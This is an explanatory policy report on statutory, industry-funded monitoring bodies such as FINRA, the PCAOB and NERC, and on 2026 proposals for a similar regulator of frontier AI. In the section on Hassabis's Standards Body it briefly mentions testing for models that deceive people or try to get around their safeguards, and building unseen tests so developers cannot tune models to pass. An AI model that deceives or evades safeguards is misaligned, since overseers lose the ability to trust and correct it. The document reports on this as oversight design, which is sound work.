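# Designing a statutorily mandated, industry-funded monitoring body for frontier AI

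## What is a statutory, industry-funded monitoring body?

A statutory, industry-funded monitoring body is an organization, created or recognized by law, that companies in an industry must join and pay for. It collects information from those companies and can penalize them. The American ones are mostly private nonprofit corporations that work under a government agency. They cover stockbrokers, company auditors, the electricity grid, horse racing and music licensing. In 2026 several authors proposed one for frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI models of the day, based mainly on the stockbrokers' regulator.

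Much of the vocabulary comes from American securities law. A self-regulatory organization, or SRO, is a private body that writes and enforces rules for its own industry under a government agency's supervision. The agency approves the body's rules, hears appeals from its decisions and sometimes approves its budget. A levy is the compulsory charge that pays for the body, though American statutes tend to call it a fee or an assessment. "Monitoring body" is a broader term than SRO because it also covers bodies where the government, rather than the industry, picks the leaders.

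### Five defining features

Five features together define the form:

1. A statute creates the body or recognizes an existing one.
2. Companies must join the body or register with it before they can do business.
3. A levy pays for it.
4. Companies must hand over the data it asks for.
5. It can impose sanctions, and a government agency supervises that power.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the firms that audit listed companies, has all five. Congress created it in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The U.S. Supreme Court described how it works in *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Bd* (2010). Every accounting firm that audits public companies, including foreign firms, must register with the Board, pay it an annual fee and follow its rules. The Board demands documents and testimony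 from the firms. It can fine a firm up to $15 million and a person up to $750,000, and it can permanently revoke a firm's registration. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates the securities markets, must approve the Board's rules and sanctions and may change them.

Other statutes combine the same elements differently. For the electricity grid, a U.S. Code provision enacted in 2005 lets the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission certify a single applicant to write and enforce reliability standards. Every user, owner and operator of the high-voltage system must comply with them. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which utilities had founded in 1968 as a voluntary council, won that certification in 2006. In horse racing, a U.S. Code provision from 2020 recognizes the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority (HISA) as a private,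 independent nonprofit. HISA makes and enforces national rules on doping, medication and racetrack safety under the oversight of the Federal Trade Commission, as a court opinion in the *HISA Petition Appendix* (2024) explains. The Mechanical Licensing Collective, which the US Copyright Office designated in 2019, fits the model less closely. It collects royalties from music streaming services for songwriters and publishers, and its main sanction is to end the license of a service that defaults.

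The companies that pay for an "industry-funded" body are not always the ones it inspects. Auditors pay the PCAOB registration and annual fees, but most of its money comes from a charge on the companies whose accounts they audit, according to the PCAOB's *Accounting Support Fee* page. Brokers and dealers also pay a share. The grid statute spreads the cost among the end users of electricity.

### From voluntary club to government agency

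These bodies occupy the middle of a scale, with voluntary industry groups at one end. AI already has such a group, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 to work together on AI safety. Its launch announcement left its charter, governance and funding to the founding companies. According to *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026), every major frontier lab except Elon Musk's xAI had joined by April 2026. Thomas wants to turn the Forum into a self-regulatory organization (SRO) and notes that it lacks statutory authority, mandatory membership and government oversight.

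A private body can enforce rules on companies without a statute. *Governing AI Without Agencies* describes organizations that issue enforceable rulebooks, run audits and punish companies by withholding membership, certification or access to a market. The American nuclear industry set up an unsupervised self-regulatory organization (SRO) of this general kind after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. But such a body cannot bind a company that is willing to accept the consequences of staying out.

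Firms cannot opt out of a supervised private body and keep doing the work it regulates. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), for example, writes and enforces conduct rules for American stockbrokers, and any firm that wants to trade securities for the public must belong. It took its present form in 2007, when the brokers' association merged its regulatory work with that of the New York Stock Exchange. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms and an industry-funded budget of $1.3 billion, nearly as large as the SEC's, by Thomas's account. The SEC approves almost all of FINRA's rules, hears appeals from its decisions and can remove its officers and directors, but FINRA's members and board choose who runs it from day to day.

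A statutory nonprofit, such as the PCAOB, is one step closer to government. Pildes argued in *Putting Power Back Into Separation of Powers Analysis*, a 2009 essay adapted from a legal brief for seven former SEC chairmen, that Congress started from the SRO model and added tighter control. The SEC appoints all five members of the Board and approves its budget, but does neither for FINRA. The $350 million budget for 2027 that the Board adopted in November 2026 still needed SEC approval when Umesh (2026) reported on it in *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*.

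Government agencies funded by fees are at the far end of the range. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has licensed and inspected civilian nuclear plants since 1975, recovers most of its budget from the companies it licenses. Congress still decides each year how much the agency may spend, so industry fees alone do not free a regulator from the annual budget process.

Legal labels are a poor guide to how public or private a body is. The U.S. Code (2011) states that the PCAOB is not an agency of the United States government, yet both sides in the 2010 case agreed that it was part of the government for constitutional purposes. It is more useful to ask who appoints the board, who approves the budget and whether a company can refuse to join.

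### Why legislatures choose this form

Most of these bodies were created after a crisis, when the industry's supervision of itself had lost credibility and full government control looked too expensive or too hard to pass into law. The US securities laws set the pattern. After the crash of 1929, President Hoover asked the New York Stock Exchange to ban stock pools, groups of traders who worked together to manipulate a share price, and the exchange refused. Yet Roosevelt's legislative drafters never seriously considered having government officials supervise the exchanges day to day, according to the SEC Historical Society's *The Institution of Experience*. As a compromise, the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 let the exchanges keep their rulebooks but required them to register with the new SEC and enforce federal law along with their own rules.

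Dealers who traded outside the exchanges tried voluntary associations from 1933, but by the later 1930s both their leaders and the SEC had concluded that an association needed legal status to be effective. According to the SEC's *Concept Release Concerning Self-Regulation*, a 2004 review of the whole system, Congress feared in 1938 that the alternative, direct regulation by the SEC, would mean more branch offices, more public spending and "minute, detailed, and rigid regulation of business conduct by law." The Maloney Act of that year let dealers' associations register as SROs too. FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, did so in 1939.

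The PCAOB's origins show most clearly what a compulsory levy is for. Before 2002, the big accounting firms reviewed one another under a Public Oversight Board that the profession funded. A former SEC chairman told Congress that no firm had given another a negative review since that board's creation in 1977. Congress also heard that the profession had cut off funding for reviews the SEC had requested of the major firms. So the 2002 act gave the PCAOB income that auditors could not withhold.

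Pildes explains why Congress rejected the alternatives in 2002. Witnesses warned that a new stand-alone agency would fight the SEC over jurisdiction. The SEC could have done the work itself, but it was short of staff, and a larger SEC budget would not have guaranteed that the extra money went to auditing. A separate nonprofit with its own levy avoided both problems. It could also pay enough to attract experienced people, since, as the U.S. Supreme Court observed, the Board can recruit from the private sector at salaries far above the government scale.

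Expertise was a leading argument for self-regulation from the beginning. According to the SEC, Congress wanted people close to the business to write and enforce the rules partly because trading practices were complicated. Robert Cook, FINRA's chief executive, made a modern version of the argument in a 2017 speech, *Why do we need self-regulatory organizations?* He argued that members help an SRO spot new risks early, and that an SRO can hold firms to ethical standards that go beyond the law, which lets it punish sharp practice that falls short of fraud. He added that industry funding is more predictable than public money, which lets the body make long-term investments.

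The speed argument applies most directly to AI. Minor changes to FINRA's rules take effect as soon as FINRA publishes them, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them. Larger revisions often take a few months. Thomas contrasts this with legislation, which can fall behind AI development between one model and the next. Thomas also applies the expertise and pay arguments to AI. Much of what a regulator would need to know is proprietary or known only to people at the labs, and the civil service struggles to hire and keep people who could interpret it.

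Nearly all of these arguments come from people who have run, supervised or defended such bodies, or who want a new one. They explain why legislatures choose this form, but they are much weaker evidence that it works. Cook said it was "relatively easy" for someone at FINRA to describe the benefits and much harder to judge objectively whether SROs deliver them. An SEC study of 1961–63 concluded that SROs naturally tend to protect their member firms, and that their regulatory work falters without vigilant SEC oversight. This danger is usually called capture, in which a regulator is steered toward the interests of the companies it regulates and away from the public's. Closeness to industry gives these bodies their expertise but also makes capture easier, and the SEC called the resulting conflict of interest inherent in self-regulation.

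### What monitoring means for frontier AI

A frontier model is an AI model among the most capable of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains one. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so laws usually set the threshold by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. These are counted in floating-point operations, or FLOPs, each a single calculation such as adding or multiplying two numbers. California's frontier AI law of 2025, for example, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. Chip speed is measured in FLOPs per second. A chip running at a thousand trillion FLOPs per second would need about 3,200 years to perform 10^26 operations, and 10,000 such chips would need just under four months.

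Few companies can assemble that much hardware. Thomas expects an AI body to have perhaps a dozen members, against FINRA's thousands.

Such a body could track computing power, incidents and deployments. For computing power, it would record how many advanced chips a developer controls, where they are and how large its training runs have been. Incidents are events in which an AI system caused serious harm or came close to it, or in which safeguards failed. Deployment records would cover which models a developer has put to use and for whom. A deployment may be external, for outside customers, or internal, for only the developer's own staff and systems. Outsiders can see much of what is deployed externally, but they may never learn of an internal deployment unless the developer reports it.

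Many proposals give the same body two jobs beyond monitoring in this narrow sense. One is writing safety standards, which means deciding what developers must do. The other is testing models before release to judge whether each is safe enough to deploy. Thomas's plan includes both. The body would set minimum testing periods and could require red teaming, in which people attack a model to find its flaws. If a model scored above a set threshold on a test of biological risk, its developer would have to submit results from further safety tests before deploying it. The body could suspend the model if the developer skipped those tests.

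The existing bodies combine these jobs too. FINRA and the PCAOB write rules and inspect companies against them, and the U.S. Code makes the grid organization responsible for standards, enforcement and periodic assessments of the whole system. A body that only monitored frontier AI would have a smaller task than the institutions it was modeled on. It could count chips and log incidents without first settling what makes a model safe, which is still an open scientific question. It would still have to write some rules, such as what counts as an incident and how soon a company must report one, and it would need penalties for companies that reported late or falsely.

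## Who has proposed such a body for frontier AI, and where do the proposals stand?

Three public proposals for a supervised, industry-funded body appeared in the United States between April and July 2026. They came from a Harvard law student, Google, and the head of Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. The White House also considered a fourth, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. All four borrowed from FINRA, the stockbrokers' regulator. By early December Congress had enacted none of them, and the largest AI companies were working on voluntary schemes instead.

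### A self-regulatory organization created by Congress

The student, Mark Thomas, published the first proposal in April in *Lawfare*, an online law and national security publication. He argued that a company that spends longer on safety releases its models later and loses customers to rivals that do not. Anthropic had recently dropped a safety guarantee for new models and gave its competitors' pace as one reason. Thomas proposed binding every frontier developer to the same rules at once. Congress would create a new supervising agency and require any AI company above certain thresholds, such as computing power, revenue and research spending, to join a self-regulatory organization. The Frontier Model Forum would become that organization, and AI companies would fund it through fees.

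The body would deal only with catastrophic risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and dangerous behavior by AI systems acting on their own. It could set rules for testing, and require companies to spend a minimum share of revenue on safety and submit to outside audits. It could fine a company that broke the rules and, in extreme cases, bar it from operating.

Three months later, Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, changed much of this. The entry test became a single compute threshold. Any organization with a model trained using 10^26 or more operations would have to join, and only a handful of models on the market had reached that level. The supervising agency would control the threshold and eventually replace it with a test of capability. Thomas would not leave this to the members, because established companies would want to set the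 threshold to their own advantage. The agency could also single out companies that had plainly arranged their affairs to stay below it.

Thomas also changed the proposed supervisor. In April Thomas wanted a new agency that would leave intact the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that evaluates frontier models before release. By July Thomas proposed splitting CAISI and turning its testing arm into the supervisor, because a new agency would be the hardest option to get through Congress and might take years to set up. Formal independence had also lost its value, since the president can remove the heads of independent agencies at will after the *Trump v. Slaughter* ruling.

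On this reasoning, independence has to come from the body's own board. Thomas therefore dropped the April idea of giving every company a seat. Members would elect the industry governors. Independent governors, who would have no material business tie to a member, would outnumber the industry governors by two or three. A candidate for an independent seat would need a majority of each group, and the supervising agency could veto the choice.

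The July version is also the only proposal with a worked-out enforcement process. Staff would audit developers on everything from the selection of training data to monitoring after release. Every model, including those meant only for the developer's own use, would have to pass safety evaluations before deployment. A company that disputed a finding would first go through a settlement process. If that failed, the dispute would go to formal adjudication, with appeals to the board, then the supervising agency, then a federal court. If the body was slow to regulate something, the agency could set it a deadline, then write the rule itself if the response was inadequate. Thomas also moved the levy from AI developers to the companies that supply computing power.

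Foreign developers would have to follow the rules but would get no vote. American cloud companies could not offer a closed foreign model, one that users can reach only through its developer's or a host's servers, until the body had certified it. The supervising agency would oversee open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and could keep a registry of cleared models. Thomas conceded that a determined user could still obtain a foreign model that had not passed.

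### Google's FARO

Google's white paper *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (June 2026) proposed a "frontier AI regulatory organization," or FARO. Like Thomas's April article, which it links to, the paper outlines a private body funded by industry, staffed by experts on market salaries and overseen by a federal agency. Any company that had developed a frontier model would become a member. The 10^26 threshold would serve as a first test, until the FARO or the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) could replace it with one based on what a model can do. The new test would be whether a model could meaningfully help with cyberattacks, or give expert-level help in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

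At first the FARO would do little testing of its own. Each developer would publish a safety framework that defined levels of risk and the precautions for each. Once a year, a professional audit firm would check whether the developer had followed its framework. Before releasing a materially new model, the developer would attest to the FARO that it had followed the framework. Auditors would not examine the models themselves until the FARO had adopted technical standards, so in the early years they would hold each company to rules the company had written. They would work from a predefined set of documents, and the company could respond to their findings before the report became final. The report would go to the FARO in confidence.

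It is unclear how much of its proposal Google means to be compulsory. The white paper describes a body that would "identify and enforce" safety measures. It cites as precedents regulators with binding rules, but also the American Medical Association, which doctors are free not to join. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, described the audits as "independent, voluntary" in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026). Google named the Commerce, Treasury and Energy departments as possible supervisors but did not choose one. It also did not specify a formula for the levy, the balance of seats on the board or any penalties.

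Under the proposal, the FARO would handle national-security risks from the most advanced models, while existing law, with some amendments, would cover chatbots and other everyday uses. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* criticized Google for helping to define what counts as an AI problem as well as recommending rules for it.

### Hassabis's Standards Body

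In his personal essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on July 14, Hassabis gave the body a more technical job. His Standards Body would test models, working with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories on national security matters. It would look for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. The body would revise the tests often, perhaps every quarter. AI companies would help design the tests at first. Later, the body would build tests the companies had never seen, so they could not tune their models to pass.

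Hassabis would have the Standards Body set thresholds on the benchmarks. A model that scored above them would count as "Frontier-class," whatever its country of origin and whether or not its weights were open, and its developer would become a "Frontier Lab." Thomas warned against this arrangement, in which a body that the industry mostly funds decides which companies its rules cover.

Under Hassabis's proposal, developers would at first voluntarily share a model for review up to 30 days before release. Once the testing had proved "effective and robust," a model would have to pass before its developer could deploy it in the US market. Hassabis did not explain who would decide when the tests met that standard, which agency would supervise the body or what would happen to a company that ignored it. The body could also coordinate a slowdown in development among the frontier companies if the risks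 became serious enough, a power that neither Thomas nor Google suggested.

Hassabis wanted the body running "before year-end" and had heard "very positive" feedback from the administration, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). He also said that the other leading labs agreed at a high level. But Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disagreed with the voluntary start and wanted a federal agency with the power to block a release from the first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

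### The Bessent plan

Three days after the essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan of its own, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy's *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Bloomberg's story, which Claims Journal ran as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), described an independent regulator that would report to the SEC and vet the safety of AI models with input from industry. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the plan.

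The choice of the SEC is the most distinctive feature. No agency has more experience supervising self-regulatory organizations, as Thomas acknowledged. But the SEC lacks the technical staff to judge whether a model could help build a biological weapon, and it lacks the security-clearance system to handle the evidence. Thomas also complained that none of the proposals then circulating explained who would check compliance or what would happen after a violation.

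| Proposal | Who must join | Who pays | Who supervises | What the body checks | What is compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas, April | Companies above thresholds such as compute, revenue and research spending | AI companies | A new agency | Safety testing before release | Membership, fees, rules |
| Thomas, July | Organizations with a model trained on 10^26 operations or more | Compute providers | An agency built from CAISI | The whole life of a model, including internal use | Membership, levy, rules |
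| Google, June | Frontier developers, at first by the same 10^26 test | Industry | Commerce, Treasury, Energy or another agency | Each developer's own framework, later the models | Unclear |
| Hassabis, July | Developers whose models pass benchmark thresholds | Mostly industry | Federal government, agency unnamed | Dangerous abilities and deception, before release | Nothing at first, later passing the tests |
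| Bessent plan, July | Not specified in public accounts | Industry, if it follows FINRA | SEC | Safety of top models | Not specified in public accounts |

These are mostly plans for setting standards and testing models. They use computing power as a threshold for coverage and, in Thomas's July version, as the base for the levy. None of Thomas, Google or Hassabis proposed a running record of how many chips a developer controls or how large its training runs are. Google favored incident reporting but did not describe how the FARO would collect the reports. Only Thomas's July version clearly covers models that a developer keeps for internal use. Under the other plans, the main check comes just before a model is released.

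### Release restrictions and a stalled order

While these proposals circulated, the federal government was intervening in model releases case by case. The Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's model Fable 5 after its release, which forced Anthropic to switch it off. The White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Officials lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations. Thomas, writing on July 30, thought that neither the developers nor the government believed this improvised approach was working. He dated it to the previous two months, which is too late to have inspired the April article, but it helps explain why an administration that had preferred to leave AI alone became interested in a regulator. Axios traced that change to an earlier scare over Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities.

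On June 2, the day after the White House issued an executive order on advanced AI, OpenAI published a competing framework that would write recent state laws into federal law, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. But Kahn (2026) judged in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* that the FINRA model had the momentum by late July.

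In August the Trump administration circulated a draft executive order calling for a self-regulatory organization for companies that produce state-of-the-art models, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*, which relied on two people who had viewed a draft. The draft probably grew out of the Bessent plan. It failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan (2026), *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*.

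Even a signed order would have fallen well short of creating a body like FINRA. Thomas argued that it takes legislation to make membership mandatory, give the body's rules legal force and exempt safety coordination from antitrust law. A president acting alone could use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government organize industry for national defense, to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers. The government could then refuse to buy AI from companies that ignored the resulting standards, which would give companies a reason to join but would not require them to.

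### The companies go ahead without the government

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that OpenAI asked in September for mandatory national rules, including incident reporting and evaluations before deployment. Within days, on September 15, OpenAI also announced that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a private standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

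On September 24, The Information reported in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* that the three companies planned to proceed without government oversight. They had wanted federal oversight at first, but changed their plan after the executive order stalled. They hoped to launch the body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its standards would cover pre-release tests, incident reports and the certification of external auditors, according to Stan, and the working group had considered several well-known people for chief executive. Nobody had set out what the Authority could do to a company that broke its standards.

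As of early December 2026 there was no public report that the Standards Authority had launched. That is still within the companies' own timetable.

Press accounts describe the Authority as modeled on FINRA, which it resembles mostly in its tasks. Unlike FINRA, it would have no legal power over its members, and no government agency would supervise it. The day after OpenAI's announcement, a coalition ranging from Consumer Reports to the Future of Life Institute objected to this kind of arrangement in a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The coalition asked the Senate to empower "the government, not AI companies" to set binding standards.

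The White House also settled for a voluntary agreement. On September 29, President Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson announced that AI executives had signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Johnson called it a statement of principles and standards. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reported that Trump called it "morally binding" and expected the companies to police one another. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that companies would carry out internal risk reviews and bring in external auditors. The Commitment therefore included at least one large developer outside the three companies behind the Standards Authority. Its scope and enforcement were unclear on the day of the announcement, and the White House had not released full details.

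### A stock exchange as AI regulator

The latest attempt uses an existing self-regulatory organization. On December 1, the Long-Term Stock Exchange (LTSE) announced that it had filed proposed AI safety standards with the SEC. The standards would require an annual independent examination of companies' AI risk policies and safeguards, along with public reporting, according to the press release carried by Traders Magazine (*Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC*, 2026). The SEC has approved unusual rules from this exchange before, including a requirement that listed companies adopt policies with a long-term focus (LTSE, *Listing Standards*). There was no sign of an SEC decision on the AI standards in the first days after the filing.

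The approach needs no new statute, because exchanges already work under the SEC as self-regulatory organizations. Its weakness is that companies can avoid it, since they choose where to list their shares and can stay private. Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Reaffirms AI Safety Pledge as Shares Begin Nasdaq Trading* (2026). The new standards would cover Anthropic only if it also listed on the Long-Term Stock Exchange or if Nasdaq adopted similar ones.

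Measured against the five defining features of a statutory monitoring body, the three live schemes compare as follows.

| Feature | Standards Authority (planned) | Joint Commitment | Long-Term Stock Exchange standards (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A statute creates or recognizes the body | No | No | Yes, as a stock exchange |
| Companies must join | No | No | No, only those that choose to list |
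| Compulsory levy | No | No | No, only listing fees |
| Legal duty to hand over data | No | No | Partly: listed companies would have to report publicly |
| Sanctions under a government agency's supervision | No | No | Yes, over listed companies only |

The voluntary schemes could still matter if Congress acts later, because it could recognize the Standards Authority, much as Thomas first suggested for the Frontier Model Forum. NERC, which monitors the electricity grid, also began as a voluntary council. Until Congress acts, any member can leave once it decides that protecting its reputation no longer justifies following the standards.

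## How do existing bodies make rules and punish violations?

FINRA, the PCAOB, NERC and HISA all write rules and impose penalties under a federal agency's supervision, and a company that loses an appeal to the agency can then go to federal court. The four differ most in what the agency can do with a rule it objects to. The SEC and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can rewrite the rule, but the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) can only send it back.

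### Who drafts and who approves

FINRA gets its powers from the securities acts of 1934 and 1938. Its staff draft a rule, its board approves it, and FINRA files it with the SEC. Member firms can comment but have no vote. The SEC has at most 240 days to decide, and must approve the rule if it is consistent with the 1934 act. If the SEC misses the deadline, the rule counts as approved. The SEC can also change FINRA's existing rules on its own initiative.

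The PCAOB follows nearly the same procedure. Its staff draft auditing standards, its five Board members vote on them, and the SEC approves them. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also gives the SEC the same power to amend the Board's rules as it has to amend FINRA's.

Congress recognized the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority (HISA) in 2020, after about 30 horses died in one season at the Santa Anita racetrack in California and federal prosecutors charged trainers and veterinarians with doping. HISA drafts its rules through expert committees, and the FTC has 60 days after publishing a proposal to approve or reject it. Originally, the FTC could do little more than approve or reject proposals and recommend changes. Congress gave the FTC the power to amend HISA's rules in December 2022, weeks after a federal appeals court held the original arrangement unconstitutional.

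NERC got its legal powers after the blackout of August 2003, which cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. NERC is the only one of the four that puts each rule to an industry vote. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 16—Conservation*, FERC may approve a reliability standard if it is just, reasonable, not unduly discriminatory and in the public interest. FERC must give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise, but not to its views on how a standard affects competition, and the statute sets no deadline for FERC to decide.

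| Body | Crisis and law | Who drafts rules | Who approves them | Can the agency rewrite them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | 1929 crash; acts of 1934 and 1938 | Staff and board | SEC | Yes |
| PCAOB | Enron and other scandals; act of 2002 | Staff and Board | SEC | Yes |
| HISA | Horse deaths and doping; act of 2020 | Committees and board | FTC | Yes, since December 2022 |
| NERC | 2003 blackout; act of 2005 | Industry experts, then an industry ballot | FERC | No, it can only send them back |

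### A grid standard for data centers, from request to penalty

NERC's latest project, which concerns the data centers that AI companies use, shows each step of rulemaking. In July 2024, data centers drawing about 1,500 megawatts dropped off the grid simultaneously after a power line fault. Suddenly losing that much demand can destabilize the grid as badly as losing a large power plant.

A standard starts with a formal request, and NERC's Standards Committee authorized this one on March 18, 2026. Four months later, FERC issued an order, *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026). NERC had already said it would file the first standards by the end of the year, but FERC made December 31 a legal deadline because it wanted "greater certainty than provided by voluntary timelines." FERC also told NERC to revise its registration criteria so that data-center owners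 would have to register, and to submit a plan for further standards by March 2027.

NERC then opened the drafts to comment for 30 days, according to its *Standards Announcement Project 2026-02 Computational Loads* (2026). One new standard covered the data that grid planners need before a large data center connects. A second covered operating data and communications, and a third covered protective equipment and the recording of disturbances. Companies cast their first votes between September 9 and 18.

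A standard passes a NERC ballot only if at least 75% of the registered voters return a ballot and the weighted vote in favor reaches two-thirds. Voters belong to ten segments, such as transmission owners, generators and large electricity users. NERC calculates the share of yes votes within each segment and then averages the segments, so that a segment with many voters cannot outvote the rest. In an example from NERC's *Weighted Segment Voting Examples* (2024), 75% of the individual votes for or against a standard were in favor. But one segment had cast more than half of those votes, and some smaller segments were less supportive, so the weighted result was 68.6%, just above the two-thirds threshold. NERC's *Standard Processes Manual* (2023) also sets out the principle that no two interest groups may dominate the process and no single one may defeat a proposal.

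The data-center standards had passed their final ballot by mid-October (Patel, 2026, *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot*). They would apply to facilities of 50 megawatts or more that connect at 100 kilovolts or above (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC's board then had to adopt them. NERC sent its proposal to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*), about eight months after the committee had authorized the work.

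That was fast for NERC, and it depended on the industry voting yes. A proposed standard on modeling new grid connections won only 32% approval in November 2025, according to the New York State Reliability Council's *NERC Reliability Standard Balloting Summary* (2025). When FERC has ordered a standard, however, Section 321 of NERC's rules lets the board submit it to FERC without the industry's approval. The board did this for a cold-weather standard, according to RTO Insider's *NERC Board Approves Cold Weather Standard*.

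Even an uncontroversial standard can take more than a year. FERC ordered changes to a cybersecurity standard in June 2025, and the industry approved them with 84% of the vote in January 2026, according to NYSRC's *NERC Std Balloting Summary RRS 306* (2026). FERC approved them on August 10, 2026, according to Ampyx Cyber's *The FERC Order and the Real Compliance Timeline* (2026). NERC's board has accepted a plan to speed up the process, partly by replacing the large ballot pools with a body of about 24 members. Some utilities fear the plan would trade quality for speed, according to Curry's *How Will the Modernization of Standards Processes and Procedures Affect Standards Development?* NERC scheduled a vote on the necessary changes to its process manual for late October, according to ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP September 2026 Update Letter* (2026).

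Suppose FERC approves the data-center standards and an owner fails to supply the operating data they require. NERC delegates most enforcement to six regional entities, nonprofit organizations that each cover part of the grid. The regional entity might discover the failure in an audit, or the owner might report it. The regional entity then notifies the owner of the alleged violation and gives it a chance to be heard. If the regional entity finds a violation, it can propose a penalty, which NERC reviews before filing a notice with FERC. The notice includes the owner's name, the standard, the facts and the penalty.

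Under FERC's regulations, in the eCFR's *Rules Concerning Certification of the Electric Reliability Organization*, the owner has 30 days to ask FERC to review the penalty. If nobody asks and FERC does not act on its own, the penalty stands automatically and can take effect on the 31st day. Asking for a review does not suspend the penalty unless FERC orders a suspension. FERC can affirm the penalty, change it, set it aside or return the case to NERC, and it can also bring its own case. An owner that loses at FERC can ask it to reconsider and then go to a federal appeals court.

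The maximum penalty is $1,584,648 per violation per day, a figure FERC adjusts for inflation. A violation that lasted 30 days could cost up to $47.5 million. Actual penalties can be far smaller because the statute ties them to the seriousness of the violation and how quickly the company tried to fix it. The New York utility Orange and Rockland agreed to pay $102,000 in a case FERC approved in July 2025, according to RTO Insider's *FAC-014* page. RTO Insider's *FERC Approves $450,000 Penalty in ReliabilityFirst* describes a settlement with a company that FERC did not name.

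### Sending a rule back or rewriting it

FERC could order NERC to produce data-center standards by a certain date but could not write them itself. If FERC finds the proposed standards inadequate, it must return ("remand") them to NERC for another attempt.

Congress gave no reason for this limit in the grid statute, but two other provisions suggest one. Congress told FERC to respect NERC's technical judgment, and it told NERC to seek recognition in Canada and Mexico, whose grids connect to the American one. If a US agency could edit the standards on its own, the countries might run one connected grid under different rules.

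A Cato Institute essay on AI regulation traces the SEC's power over brokers' rules to disappointment with a lighter approach. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, expected the exchanges to lead while "Government would keep the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door." Self-regulation fell short of what the markets needed, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC more power. It can now "abrogate, add to, and delete from" the rules of any self-regulatory organization it supervises.

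The SEC's power to amend exchanges' rules has limits. In 1988 the SEC used it to bar exchanges from listing companies that reduced existing shareholders' voting rights. A federal appeals court struck down the ban in 1990 because it regulated how companies govern themselves, which went beyond the purposes of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. Thomas notes that the SEC rarely uses this power, so it probably matters mostly as a threat.

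Under Thomas's July plan, the agency could set the AI body a deadline for writing a rule, then write the rule itself if the body missed it. This combines FERC's power to order a rule with the SEC's power to write one. He reasons that without outside pressure, an industry body would write one set of rules to satisfy the statute and then stop. Companies would rather draft a rule themselves than have an agency do it, so a deadline and a credible threat of agency rulemaking should keep them working.

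He argues against the FERC model because FERC "cannot impose consequences for an inadequate response." That is too strong, since FERC reviews NERC's performance every five years, must approve its budget and can start proceedings to withdraw its certification if NERC ignores an order. But withdrawing the certification of the only organization that does this work is a drastic response to one weak standard. *When Should the FERC Defer to the NERC*, an article in the *Energy Law Journal*, describes a 2010 dispute between the two, when FERC found that NERC had carried out some of its instructions too slowly or not at all.

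A power to intervene would matter more in AI because the industry has so few companies. If a body with twelve members put its rules to a two-thirds vote, five companies could block any rule. Thomas avoids this by having technical staff draft the rules and the board approve them, without a member vote.

The opposite danger is that an agency takes over the drafting for political reasons. Thomas would limit the agency's edits to subjects listed in the statute, require public comment on its requests, make it give reasons and let courts settle disputes. The Cato essay argues that this balance probably can't last, because close supervision brings back the approvals, appeals and delays that self-regulation was meant to avoid, and that securities regulation has moved steadily in that direction for 90 years.

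Thomas's proposals show some of that strain. In April he wanted minor changes, such as updates to a testing benchmark, to take effect at once, while the agency had a period in which it could suspend them. In July he wrote that constitutional limits on private power require the supervising agency to approve every new rule. Read literally, that would eliminate the fast track for minor changes, which was a large part of the case for using this kind of body. A statute could keep some of the speed by having the agency approve a rule once and letting the body's staff set technical details, such as the questions in a test.

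### Sanctions and appeals

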